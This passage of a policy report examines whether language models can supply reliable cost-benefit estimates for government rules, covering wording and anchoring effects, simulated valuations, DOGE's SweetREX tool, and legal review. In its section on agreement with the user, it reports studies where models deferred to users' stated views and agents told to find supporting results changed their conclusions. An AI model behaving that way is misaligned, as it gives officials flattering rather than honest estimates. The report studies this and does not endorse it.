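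Asking in advance for a forecast under each decision doesn't solve this, because the decision is itself evidence about the conditions that led to it. Suppose the agency is likely to adopt the rule only after a year with many accidents. A forecaster might then correctly expect 12 deaths if the agency adopts it and 9 if it doesn't, even though the rule saves lives. An official who subtracted one forecast from the other would wrongly conclude that the rule causes three extra deaths a year.

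Randomized trials avoid this problem by using a control group. A model's record of predicting trial results is therefore more relevant to estimating a treatment effect than its rank on ForecastBench. Few rules have a control group, but a rule that takes effect at different times in different places, such as the states' limits on buying sugary drinks with food aid, can provide something similar.

Researchers can also test models on simulated worlds, which can be run both with and without a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asks models baseline questions about how a simulated world will develop and interventional questions about what happens after a change. The simulation provides true answers to both, whereas only one of the two outcomes can be observed in the real world. But the simulation's designers also wrote the rules that determine how its world responds, so a model could do well there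 without knowing how real firms would react to a regulation.

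## Sensitivity to wording, anchors and choice of model

The hours that firms will spend complying with a rule do not depend on how an official words a question about them. If a model gives cost estimates of $18 million and $24 million a year for two equivalent questions, at least one is wrong, and a rule with $21 million in annual benefits passes or fails a cost-benefit test depending on which question the official asked. Someone who wanted a particular result could also keep rewording the question until the model produced it.

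Some changes in wording should change the answer, because they change the quantity in question. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), AI models estimated the average ransom from a cyberattack. The original instructions could mean the average among victims who pay, about $550,000, or the average across all successful attacks, about $165,000. After the researchers clarified the instructions, GPT-5.1's lowest estimates rose from around $170,000 to around $550,000. A request for a rule's "average cost per firm" is similarly ambiguous if the official doesn't say whether to count firms that already comply.

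A model's estimate for the same question can change because of random variation between runs, whether the prompt describes an outcome as a gain or a loss (framing), a number that happens to be in the prompt (anchoring), or a view the user signals (sycophancy). Each needs its own test, because averaging many runs removes only the random variation.

### Random variation between runs

Language models generate text partly at random. Users can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) warns that identical prompts can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero.

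Numerical forecasts often vary little when a model repeats them. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model made the same forecast three times for each of 6,075 responses to a survey of chief financial officers. About 96% of the variance came from differences between the survey responses and 4% from repetition. The models in Vivalt's trial forecasts were similarly consistent. A 4% share can still matter. If the forecasts as a whole had a standard deviation of 10 points, repeated answers to one question would have a standard deviation of 2 points.

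Yes-or-no conclusions are less stable, because a small difference in method can change the answer. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed identical simulated data and decided whether financial returns were predictable. Two runs disagreed 12% of the time with an Opus model from Anthropic, 15% with OpenAI's Sol and 20% with OpenAI's Terra. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, all three runs agreed on only 45% of the samples that contained no predictability. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that some models excluded files or read years differently when they wrote code to analyse data.

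Averaging several answers is an easy way to reduce this variation. If single answers have a standard deviation of $3 million, the average of nine has a standard deviation of $1 million.

### Gains and losses

People tend to prefer a sure outcome when a question describes gains and to gamble when it describes losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested whether models do the same. In one scenario, 600 people are at risk from an outbreak. A safe programme saves 200 for certain, and a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The loss version describes the same safe programme as one under which 400 people will die for certain.

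The table shows how much less often, in percentage points, each model chose the safe option under the loss wording. Before choosing, a model could read up to four "cards" with details such as cost and timing.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
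| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Most of the cards counted against the risky option, which could explain the smaller gaps with cards. A model that chooses the safe option nearly every time will have almost no gap, whether or not the extra facts made it less sensitive to wording. The smaller gaps therefore don't show that an agency could reduce this sensitivity by supplying background documents. Among 198 students who answered the same scenarios, the gap was 19 points for decisions made after reading at most one card.

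These are older models, and all six answered without reasoning first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles and found that they fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly maximised the expected payoff and hardly responded to the framing or the order of the options. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 responded strongly to both, more than the 360 human participants did. Comparisons between versions of the same open-weight models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference.

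Unlike choices between gambles, advice often has no expected payoff that a model can calculate. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) put high-stakes questions to seven models, stating the same probability as a gain or as a loss. The recommendation changed category in 2,153 of 6,644 cases, or 32%. Most of the changes were into or out of "uncertain", and the most common was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording.

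A model's choice can also stay the same while the probabilities it assigns change with the wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev, which chose the certain option in all 1,000 answers to one scenario, regardless of wording. Yet the loss wording lowered the probability that Jev assigned to the risky option by an average of 10.7 points. An analyst who used such probabilities in a cost-benefit analysis would get a different net benefit from each wording.

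### Adopting a rule or repealing it

An agency can use its own rules to test whether framing changes a model's estimates. Suppose a rule would require 4,000 firms to hire an outside inspector once a year. An analyst tells a model that the rule is not in force and asks what firms would spend each year if the government adopted it. In a separate conversation, the analyst says the rule is in force and asks what firms would save each year if the government repealed it. Firms buy the inspections yearly, so they have no costs they have already paid and cannot recover. Both questions therefore compare the same two situations, and the answers should match.

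Suppose that over ten runs of each question the average is $24 million for adoption and $18 million for repeal, and that single answers have a standard deviation of $2 million. The gap is $6 million, or 29% of the midpoint. Its standard error is √(2²/10 + 2²/10) ≈ $0.9 million, so random variation is a very unlikely explanation. If the rule brings $21 million in benefits a year, the two answers have these consequences:

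| Question | Model's answer | Net benefit of the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule? | Costs $24m | $21m − $24m = −$3m | Do not adopt |
| Repeal the rule? | Saves $18m | $18m − $21m = −$3m | Do not repeal |

The government would keep the rule if it were already in force but would not adopt it otherwise. If the two answers were swapped, adopting the rule and then repealing it would each appear to produce a gain of $3 million. The gap would also distort the American cost allowance, because an agency that adopted this rule and repealed an identical one would record $6 million in added costs even though firms' total spending had not changed.

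The test works only if the prompts rule out real differences between adoption and repeal. If the rule required equipment, for example, repeal would save less than adoption cost, because firms would already have bought it. Firms might also keep their inspectors after a repeal out of habit, so the analyst should tell the model to assume they don't. Even then, matching answers show only that the model is consistent, since both could be wrong by the same amount.

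Some evidence suggests that recent models would do well. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models 32 everyday decisions, labelled one option at random as the status quo and set the cost of switching to zero. Tests on models released in 2026 found no confirmed shift towards or away from the status quo, although a small shift remains possible. Mentioning past spending may be riskier. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a sunk-cost effect of 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

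### Anchoring on a number in the prompt

Officials often have a figure in mind, such as an industry group's estimate, and may include it in the question. Jhang measured how far such a figure pulls the answer, using 50 factual questions with known numerical answers. For each question, the models got one number 1.5 times the true value and, in a separate call, another equal to the true value divided by 1.5. The index is:

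Anchoring index = ln(estimate with high number / estimate with low number) / ln(high number / low number)

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. When the prompt said the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, so its estimates were about 3% higher with the high number than with the low one. Qwen3 8B scored 0.95, so its estimates more than doubled.

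Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one cut Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss's to 0.20. In a later experiment, Jhang described the same data as success rates or as failure rates. Asking models to attach weights to their estimates widened the gap between their answers to the two descriptions by 3.9 points.

Jhang's results probably understate the risk for policy estimates, because the questions had answers that models could recall, and no model can recall the cost of a rule that does not exist yet. GPT-6.1 Sol recalled so many of the answers that Jhang dropped anchoring from that model's confirmatory tests. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* cites a 2026 experiment by Owusu and Feldman, in which models with low confidence followed anchors even when their answers without anchors were accurate, while confident models resisted anchors even when their answers were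 wrong.

Other tests suggest anchoring persists in newer models. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning models were the least affected, but no countermeasure removed the effect. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* found anchoring in all ten models it tested, with scores of 9.6 points for Claude Fable 5, 26.0 for Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

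An earlier official estimate is evidence, and a good analyst would give it some weight. But a model may give similar weight to a bad figure, as some models did with false study results in the tests of published economic effects. An agency that wants an independent check on its own estimate should leave that estimate out of the prompt.

### Agreement with the user

Pradhan and colleagues found that some models' policy advice follows the side the user favours, but their questions had no right answers. *CheatBench* (2026) tests probability estimates instead, such as the chance that fusion will supply the grid by 2050. Models see each of its seven questions in three versions: alone, with a line from a user in the field who believes the event will happen, and with a line from one who doubts it. The researchers chose these questions because models' forecasts had moved in both directions in earlier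 screening, so the test shows that numerical forecasts can follow the user's view, but not how often they do.

A specialist's opinion is evidence, so it is reasonable for a model's estimate to change somewhat in response. *BASIL* (2025) separates this from deference to the user by comparing answers to the same question with no opinion, with a third party's opinion, and with the user's opinion. Suppose a model gives a rule a 30% chance of reducing injuries, 40% if a third party expects it to, and 55% if the user does. The rise from 30% to 40% is a response to evidence, and the further rise to 55% is deference to the user.

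*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on a policy question. It used two agents that write and run their own analyses, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent tested 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. When the prompt signalled an anti-immigration view, the agents changed their methods, but their overall estimates and conclusions stayed the same. When the prompt told them to look for supporting results, the share of Claude Code's runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates hardly changed. An official would have to read the estimates as well as the conclusion to avoid being misled.

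Estimates did move in another experiment on the same question, reported in *Inference after coding agents* (2026). There, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona reported a significant negative effect on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona reported a significant positive one. The prompts may explain the difference. An anti-immigration persona in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), which studies the same question, includes an instruction to trust one's own judgement about which findings are most credible. An agent that runs many analyses and then picks those it judges credible has more room to favour its assigned view.

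### Choice of model and prompt

The answer can also depend on which model is used. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found that models produced substantially different numbers from the same accounting and finance texts. It recommends averaging the numbers from several providers' models, but calls this only a partial remedy.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran an anchoring test in 2,430 versions, which differed in the model, the instructions, the question and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong movement away from the anchor, so a researcher could pick versions to support almost any conclusion. Each extra run takes seconds and costs pennies, and if an official tries twenty prompts and reports only one, readers can't tell that the other nineteen were run.

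Results are not always this fragile, since rewording the prompt barely changed the accuracy gap in the study of ideological bias.

### Simulated willingness to pay

Economists often use surveys to value benefits that have no market price, such as a statistical life or a shorter journey. Some surveys have people choose between options with different prices instead of asking what they would pay. Such surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried asking models to answer as people would. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes an early laptop study by Brand and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's values for storage and memory were 64–90% of the human ones.

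The value of travel time is a standard input to cost-benefit analyses of transport projects. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) had GPT-4o play drivers with different incomes and rank 13 routes that varied in price, duration and the presence of trucks. Its answers implied that an hour was worth $7.92 on average, within the $6.02–10.56 range from a human survey that used the same routes. That survey dates from 2001, so its results may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

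Yan and colleagues then raised the prices and left the travel times unchanged. Their regressions imply these values for a woman in her twenties with a degree, who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business:

| Average price of an hour saved among the routes | GPT-4o's implied value of an hour |
|---|---|
| $6.60 | $8 |
| $19.40 | $20 |
| $29.10 | $28 |
| $48.50 | $43 |

GPT-4o's value of time almost matches the average price offered in the question. For a road project that saves a million hours a year, the estimated annual benefit would be $8 million or $43 million, depending on the prices the analyst chose. Surveys of people have the same fault, and Yan and colleagues treat the similarity as a strength of the model. It may be a strength for simulating a survey, but an agency that wants to know what an hour is worth gets a number that mostly reflects its own question. GPT-4o also adjusted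 its values for the driver's income less than people do.

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, ran a stronger test by having GPT-5.4 answer before the human results were published. They showed 2,907 Americans pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income, length of life and hardship at work, and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. Its choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.22. Its answers to repeated questions were also more consistent than people's, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.49.

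The money values were less accurate. GPT-5.4's value of longer life, calculated by dividing its estimated weight on longevity by its weight on income, was about 45% above the human value when it answered directly, a gap that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, the value was about 127% above, which chance does not easily explain. Reasoning seems to protect models against framing, but here it made the valuations worse. Suppose people value a rule's longevity benefits at $20 million a year and the rule costs $24 million. GPT-5.4's values would raise the benefits to about $29 million or $45 million, and the rule would wrongly pass a cost-benefit test either way.

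When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it was also sensitive to the order of the stories. The effect of showing a story first was about five times as strong as for people, and in the opposite direction. Abdel Haq and colleagues could adjust for this because they varied the order, but an official who asked about one pair of options in only one order could not make that adjustment.

Results for other goods are mixed. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, derived meaningful values from larger models' travel choices, but these differed systematically from human benchmarks. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), the best model predicted 77% of people's home heating choices, but the researchers judged this insufficient for practical use. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) tested predictions of what people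 would accept to give up various goods. It found that detailed context about respondents improved the predictions, while changing the temperature or prompting strategy made little difference. Adding respondents' demographics and attitudes did not meaningfully help for the life stories.

A model's agreement with a survey is also weak evidence when the survey is wrong. People often give nearly the same value for a small benefit and a large one, a fault economists call scope insensitivity. Suppose respondents would pay $100 for a 1-in-100,000 cut in their risk of dying and $110 for a cut twice as large. For risks this small, the payment should roughly double. Instead, the first answer implies that a statistical life is worth $10 million, and the second implies $5.5 million. An analyst can put both questions to a model in separate conversations. If the model also answers $100 and $110, it has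 matched the survey but has not provided a usable value.

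## Language models in government rulemaking

Several American government bodies now use language models when they write or repeal rules. The table covers cases that documents or officials have described.

| Government body | What it uses a model for | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Department | Drafting rules, sorting public comments | Text and labels |
| Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Finding sections to delete, drafting the repeals | A list and text, with an economic estimate promised |
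| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Drafting repeals | Text |
| Treasury Department | Finding rules to rescind, drafting documents | A list and text |
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Marking comments as for, against or neutral | Labels |
| Virginia | Comparing rules with statutes and with neighbouring states' rules | A list |

In these cases, no model is known to have supplied a cost or benefit figure for a published rule. Agencies seldom disclose how they used AI on a particular rule, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

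Lists and drafts still affect cost-benefit analysis, because a list can determine which rules an agency's economists examine and the public sees their numbers in a draft.

### Drafting at the Transportation Department

In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees watched a demonstration of how Google's Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica reported on the plan in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six staff members. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80–90% of the work, then gave it a topic from the audience. Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which an agency announces and explains a planned rule. One employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself was missing.

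The department mainly wanted speed. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for OIRA, the White House review office, in 30 days, because Gemini can draft one in 20 minutes or less. Zerzan wanted rules that were "good enough" rather than perfect. According to one staff member, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

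These accounts describe Gemini writing text, not estimating a rule's effects. But an agency must assess the costs and benefits of a significant rule before OIRA reviews it, so the 30 days would have to include the economic analysis unless someone had already done it. In the safety example from the first section, Gemini could take only minutes to write a fluent justification that assumes a 25% cut in deaths, but it takes much longer to find out whether the true cut is closer to 15%, which would make the rule a net loss.

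Staff members feared that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Three people at the demonstration said the presenter showed little concern about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, because employees would catch them. But fewer employees are now available to check, as the department's workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by almost 4,000, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump returned to office. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules.

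The plan may be less ambitious in practice. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim that it was leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing. By August 2026, the department's published AI plans included a system for sorting public comments and detecting their sentiment, according to a Bloomberg article excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

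In an earlier test, *AI-Generated Regulations* (Raso, 2025) compared a final rule written by a generative model with the one the Transportation Department had issued. The model's recommendations seemed to depend too much on how many commenters supported a position and too little on the strength of their evidence. Its explanations were also thinner than those agencies normally provide, though it did better at summarising comments. Newer models probably write fuller explanations, but that alone would not make their estimates more accurate.

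### DOGE's list of rules to delete

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led in early 2025, built a tool for choosing regulations to repeal. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about DOGE and AI* (2025) quotes a Washington Post report on slides dated 1 July 2025 that the newspaper obtained from the project. DOGE planned to run the tool on about 200,000 federal regulations and expected to eliminate about half. According to the slides, the tool took less than two weeks to decide what should happen to 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations, and it had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

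SweetREX, named after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, ran mainly on Gemini, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA*. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), which the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through freedom-of-information requests, describes how the tool worked. It compared each section of a regulation with the statutes that authorised it and recommended keeping the section, deleting it or deleting part of it. Employees reviewed these recommendations in a spreadsheet, and the tool then drafted the repeal documents.

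Deletion was the default. Employees had to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the tool had marked for deletion, but only about one to justify deleting a section that it would have kept. Mistaken deletions were therefore more likely to go uncorrected than mistaken decisions to keep a rule.

One HUD employee said that the tool made several errors. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that the tool flagged some regulations as based on a misunderstanding of the law, when it had misread the complex wording.

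DOGE gave the tool nine criteria for recommending deletion, most of them legal. Only one compared costs with benefits, and it applied when a regulation's costs to private parties "appear to outweigh public benefits" as a matter of high-level policy. The inputs DOGE listed for the model were statutes and other legal authorities, with no data on firms' spending or on the harms a regulation prevents. A model applying this criterion would have had to rely on the regulation's wording and its training.

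DOGE told HUD staff that the drafts would include a "basic economic impact", with a more complex version to follow in a month or so. It also promised that the tool would ensure savings from repeals at least offset the costs of new rules. To show that, an agency needs a cost estimate for each repealed rule, which a list of sections to delete doesn't provide.

DOGE's estimates of staff time were no better supported. It assumed that lawyers would need 10 hours without AI, and 12 minutes with it, to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop (*DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*) that this work often took weeks, even on rules the department was trying to issue quickly.

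It is unclear whether any repeal resulted from the tool. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, and its public inventory of AI uses does not list SweetREX. In July 2025, a White House spokesperson said no single plan had been approved.

### How DOGE reached $3.3 trillion

DOGE's slides estimate that eliminating half of all regulations would produce an economic gain of $3.3 trillion a year. The Cato Institute traced the figure to DOGE adding together four estimates of the cost of regulation and dividing by two. The last column gives the separate gains in the slides, rounded.

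| Item | Assumed yearly cost of all regulation | Claimed yearly gain from cutting half |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | $3.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Reduced investment | $1.2 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| Lower sales revenue | $2.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| Federal enforcement | $0.175 trillion | $0.085 trillion |
| Total | $6.675 trillion | about $3.3 trillion |

The calculation does not use the tool's findings about any particular rule. Even if each of the 1,083 HUD sections counted as a separate regulation, the tool would have covered only about 0.5% of the 200,000.

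Cato supports deregulation but rejects DOGE's figure, partly because of double counting. The compliance item relies on a National Association of Manufacturers study that used surveys of business executives to estimate that regulation lowers US GDP by about $2 trillion compared with the country whose executives are most satisfied with their rules. GDP already includes investment, sales and government spending, so adding losses in those areas counts some of the damage twice. Without those three items, DOGE's method gives $1.55 trillion, less than half of the original claim.

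DOGE also assumed that half of the regulations account for half of the cost. Cato argues that rules that no law requires and no agency needs are unlikely to be the expensive ones. In one set of banking rules, a single section accounted for 47% of the violations reported through 2024 but only 1.5% of the words. San Francisco found a requirement to report on newspaper racks that no longer existed, and repealing it would save almost nothing. If the regulations DOGE wanted to delete accounted for a tenth of the $3.1 trillion, deleting them would save $310 billion.

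DOGE's calculation ignores benefits. Cato mentions this only in passing, but it is the most serious fault for a cost-benefit analysis. The safety rule from the first section costs $24 million a year and yields $32.5 million in benefits. DOGE's method would count its repeal as a gain of $24 million, but the country would have a net loss of $8.5 million. The omission is large for real rules too. For the fiscal year 2023 rules with monetary estimates of both costs and benefits, OMB's lowest estimate of annual benefits is more than twice its highest estimate of annual costs.

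### Virginia's review tool

Virginia uses AI in a more limited way. Its Office of Regulatory Management reviews the cost-benefit analyses of the state's 66 agencies. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* (2025), the office had cut regulatory requirements by 26.8% and was saving Virginians about $1.2 billion a year by July 2025. The office achieved this without AI, so the savings don't show what a model can do.

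The office then worked with a start-up on a tool to find rules that differ from their authorising statutes, go beyond what a statute requires or rest on outdated statutes. The tool also compares Virginia's rules with those of neighbouring states, and it gives officials a list of rules to review.

Reeve Bull, the office's director, argues that if a neighbouring state has a looser rule and no complaints or evidence of harm, Virginia should review its own rule. That is a good reason to review a rule but not enough to repeal it. Suppose Virginia requires 1,500 hours of training for a licence and its neighbour requires 1,000. The tool can find the difference, but someone still has to estimate how many injuries the extra 500 hours prevent. A lack of evidence of harm may mean only that nobody has measured it. Michael Mandel, an economist at the Progressive Policy Institute, pointed out at the same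 event that regulations are very detailed while data on their real-world results are sparse.

### How courts review an agency's reasoning

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic procedure for making and repealing federal rules. An agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments, considers them and issues a final rule with an explanation. Anyone with standing to sue can then ask a court to strike the rule down.

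Judges examine the agency's explanation and evidence rather than redoing the cost-benefit analysis, and they can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the Supreme Court's test, as summarised in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026), an agency fails if it relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to reflect expert judgement. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, notes that this review is deferential in theory but can be rigorous in practice.

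Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* explains that agencies must disclose the main facts, data and assumptions behind a proposed rule. If they use a computer model, they must also explain its assumptions and methodology. An economist who builds a spreadsheet can list every assumption in it, but an official who asks Gemini how much a safety rule will reduce deaths gets a number and perhaps a plausible explanation, with no reliable account of how the model produced the number. A court might accept evidence that the model had accurately predicted similar effects, but this is untested.

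Critics of the administration expect AI to make repeals harder to defend. According to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, a July 2026 report on a panel discussion, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute warned that courts look for a rational connection between the evidence and the decision, and that an agency may be unable to show one if nobody knows how the AI reached its answer. Former federal officials gave a similar warning in the August Bloomberg article. The Center for Progressive Reform adds that if a model gives weight to a factor Congress ruled out, the agency could rely on that factor without knowing it.

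Some supporters of deregulation share part of this concern. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) welcomes DOGE's tool but notes that agencies usually have to defend a final rule with the reasoning they published alongside it. A court could therefore strike down a rule over an AI error that would have been easy to correct earlier.

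### What happens when nobody knows AI was involved

These legal arguments work best when the challenger knows that an agency used AI. Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) reports the law professor Bridget Dooling's argument that challengers usually won't know, because agencies do not say which rules they drafted with AI and readers may be unable to recognise the text. The presumption of regularity makes this problem worse, since courts assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Dooling argues that agencies had already weakened this presumption by having contractors write rules, and that AI undermines it completely.

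Challengers can still object when an agency gives no source for a predicted 25% cut in deaths, whether the figure came from a model or an official. An estimate with a plausible explanation is harder to challenge. If a model gives one cost for adopting a rule and another for repealing it, as in the earlier inspection example, an agency could justify either keeping or repealing the rule by reporting only one answer. Its analysis would look complete, and readers would not know about the other answer.

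In a comment on a proposed civil-service rule, Ascher's organisation therefore asked the Office of Personnel Management not just to admit any use of AI, but to provide the prompts, the outputs and an account of how staff used and checked them. HUD's documents show why the prompts matter, because the public can read the nine criteria but not everything DOGE told the model to do with them. DOGE described more than 8,000 words of prompts, but HUD marked those slides "Exemption 5", the part of freedom-of-information law that lets agencies withhold internal deliberations.

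An agency whose instructions favour one result also risks a court finding that it gave a "contrived" reason for a decision it had already made, according to Notice & Comment, an administrative-law blog. HUD's instructions, which made deletion the default, could support such a claim, but they became public only because someone requested them.

### Whether AI would improve cost-benefit analysis

In *Designing a national benefit–cost analysis system* (2025), Whittington, a planning and environment professor at the University of North Carolina, argues that cost-benefit analyses are often poor because governments lack qualified analysts, and because analysts are too optimistic and some deliberately misrepresent the results. Whittington thinks AI could ease the shortage, especially in low- and middle-income countries, and proposes an open chatbot trained on past analyses, official guidance and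 academic research. The chatbot could also learn to correct for optimism and misrepresentation. However, Whittington still considers it speculative that AI could produce a whole analysis with little human help.

The case for using language models is strongest for routine work that someone can check. Whittington's list includes reviewing drafts, finding up-to-date values and checking spreadsheets. Rinehart's ten-year totals for California's AI rules seem to be about nine times too high because of a mistake that checking the calculations could have caught.

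Correcting optimism is much harder, because a chatbot trained on past analyses would learn their optimism. Its developers would need to know what the policies actually achieved, but each retrospective study covers only a few dozen rules. The academic literature may not help much either. Whittington lists seven recent papers with high returns, including one that puts the benefits of electronic government purchasing at 142 to 473 times the costs in lower-middle-income countries. A chatbot trained on such papers without later results could treat those returns as normal.

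A well-trained chatbot would not stop an analyst who wants a particular answer. An official who misrepresents results today could tell the chatbot to look for supporting ones. In an experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, such an instruction changed an AI agent's conclusions but hardly changed its estimates. Whittington suggests that reviewers and the public use the chatbot to criticise an analysis, which is more promising because the person who wants the result would not control the questions.

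Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, opposes using current AI for regulatory impact analysis. Skerry argues that checking every source a model used, and looking for evidence it missed, would probably take longer than having experts do the research. This objection applies to an open-ended literature review but not to checking a sum. Ascher (2026) argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that agencies should not use a model when verifying its answer takes as much effort as doing the analysis. Forecasts of a new rule's effect are a difficult case for this test, since reading cannot verify them before the rule takes effect.

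Ascher also recommends asking a model the same question several times and trusting the answers more when they agree. That helps with random variation but not with errors the model repeats, such as those GPT-4o made in Chen and colleagues' test.

Broughel (2026), an economist who studies regulation, doubts in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that better tools would lead to better decisions. Broughel was responding to an essay by Nick Caputo, who works on AI governance at Johns Hopkins University. Caputo had argued that AI could improve how agencies gather information and reason, and could make their decisions easier to scrutinise. Broughel replies that an agency's published reasons may not be the ones that determined its decision. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI may only give them better-looking justifications. DOGE's $3.3 trillion figure fits this concern because it gave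 a numerical justification for a goal the administration had already set.

Broughel also expects AI to damage the evidence agencies receive. Writing a detailed comment used to take expertise and money, so its quality suggested that the sender knew the subject and had something at stake. Now anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment with little of either, and agencies may start to discount them all. Informed commenters would then have less reason to make the effort. Cost estimates would suffer, because firms' comments are one of the few sources on how long compliance takes. Fake comments were a problem even before generative AI. An investigation found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 repeal of internet rules were fake. Such comments could easily mislead a model that counts supporters, as the one in Raso's test seemed to.

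In a reply published with the article, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But Caputo argues that advanced AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly.

This would work only if agencies published enough for outsiders to examine. Outsiders could recalculate Rinehart's totals because Rinehart published the hours, wages and number of firms, but they cannot rerun SweetREX without its full prompts. Broughel's objection is also stronger for an agency's reasons than for its numbers, because nobody outside the agency can observe why an official wanted a rule. If the agency predicts that firms will spend $24 million a year, a survey of those firms can test that, whatever the official's motives were.

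## Validation a regulator would need

A survey of firms can show whether a prediction about one rule was right. But before an agency relies on a model's estimate for a new rule, it needs to know how large the model's errors usually are, which requires testing the model on many rules. American and British standards for official analysis cover parts of such a test, but none states how accurate a model has to be.

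### What existing standards require

Under the Information Quality Act of 2000, OMB oversees the quality of the information that agencies publish. OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) set higher standards for more important information. OMB's memorandum *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2019) reserves the strictest standards for "influential" information, meaning a principal basis for a decision that officials would find it hard to reach without it. The predicted cut in deaths in the safety example would qualify, because it determines whether the rule is worthwhile.

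Under the guidelines, agencies must publish enough about an influential analysis for qualified outsiders to reproduce it. For machine learning, that means at least the methods, algorithms, parameters and assumptions, and a footnote extends the guidelines to future forms of AI. The guidelines also cover outside information once an agency relies on it, so they apply even if a company built the model. Affected parties can request a correction, and the agency should answer their technical arguments point by point within 120 days.

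Reproducing a number does not show that it is accurate. If an agency published its prompt, the model's version and all ten answers, outsiders could get $24 million a year every time they asked, even if firms actually spent $40 million. Outsiders could examine the model's parameters only if the agency used an open-weight model, because a commercial model's parameters are trade secrets, which the guidelines let agencies protect.

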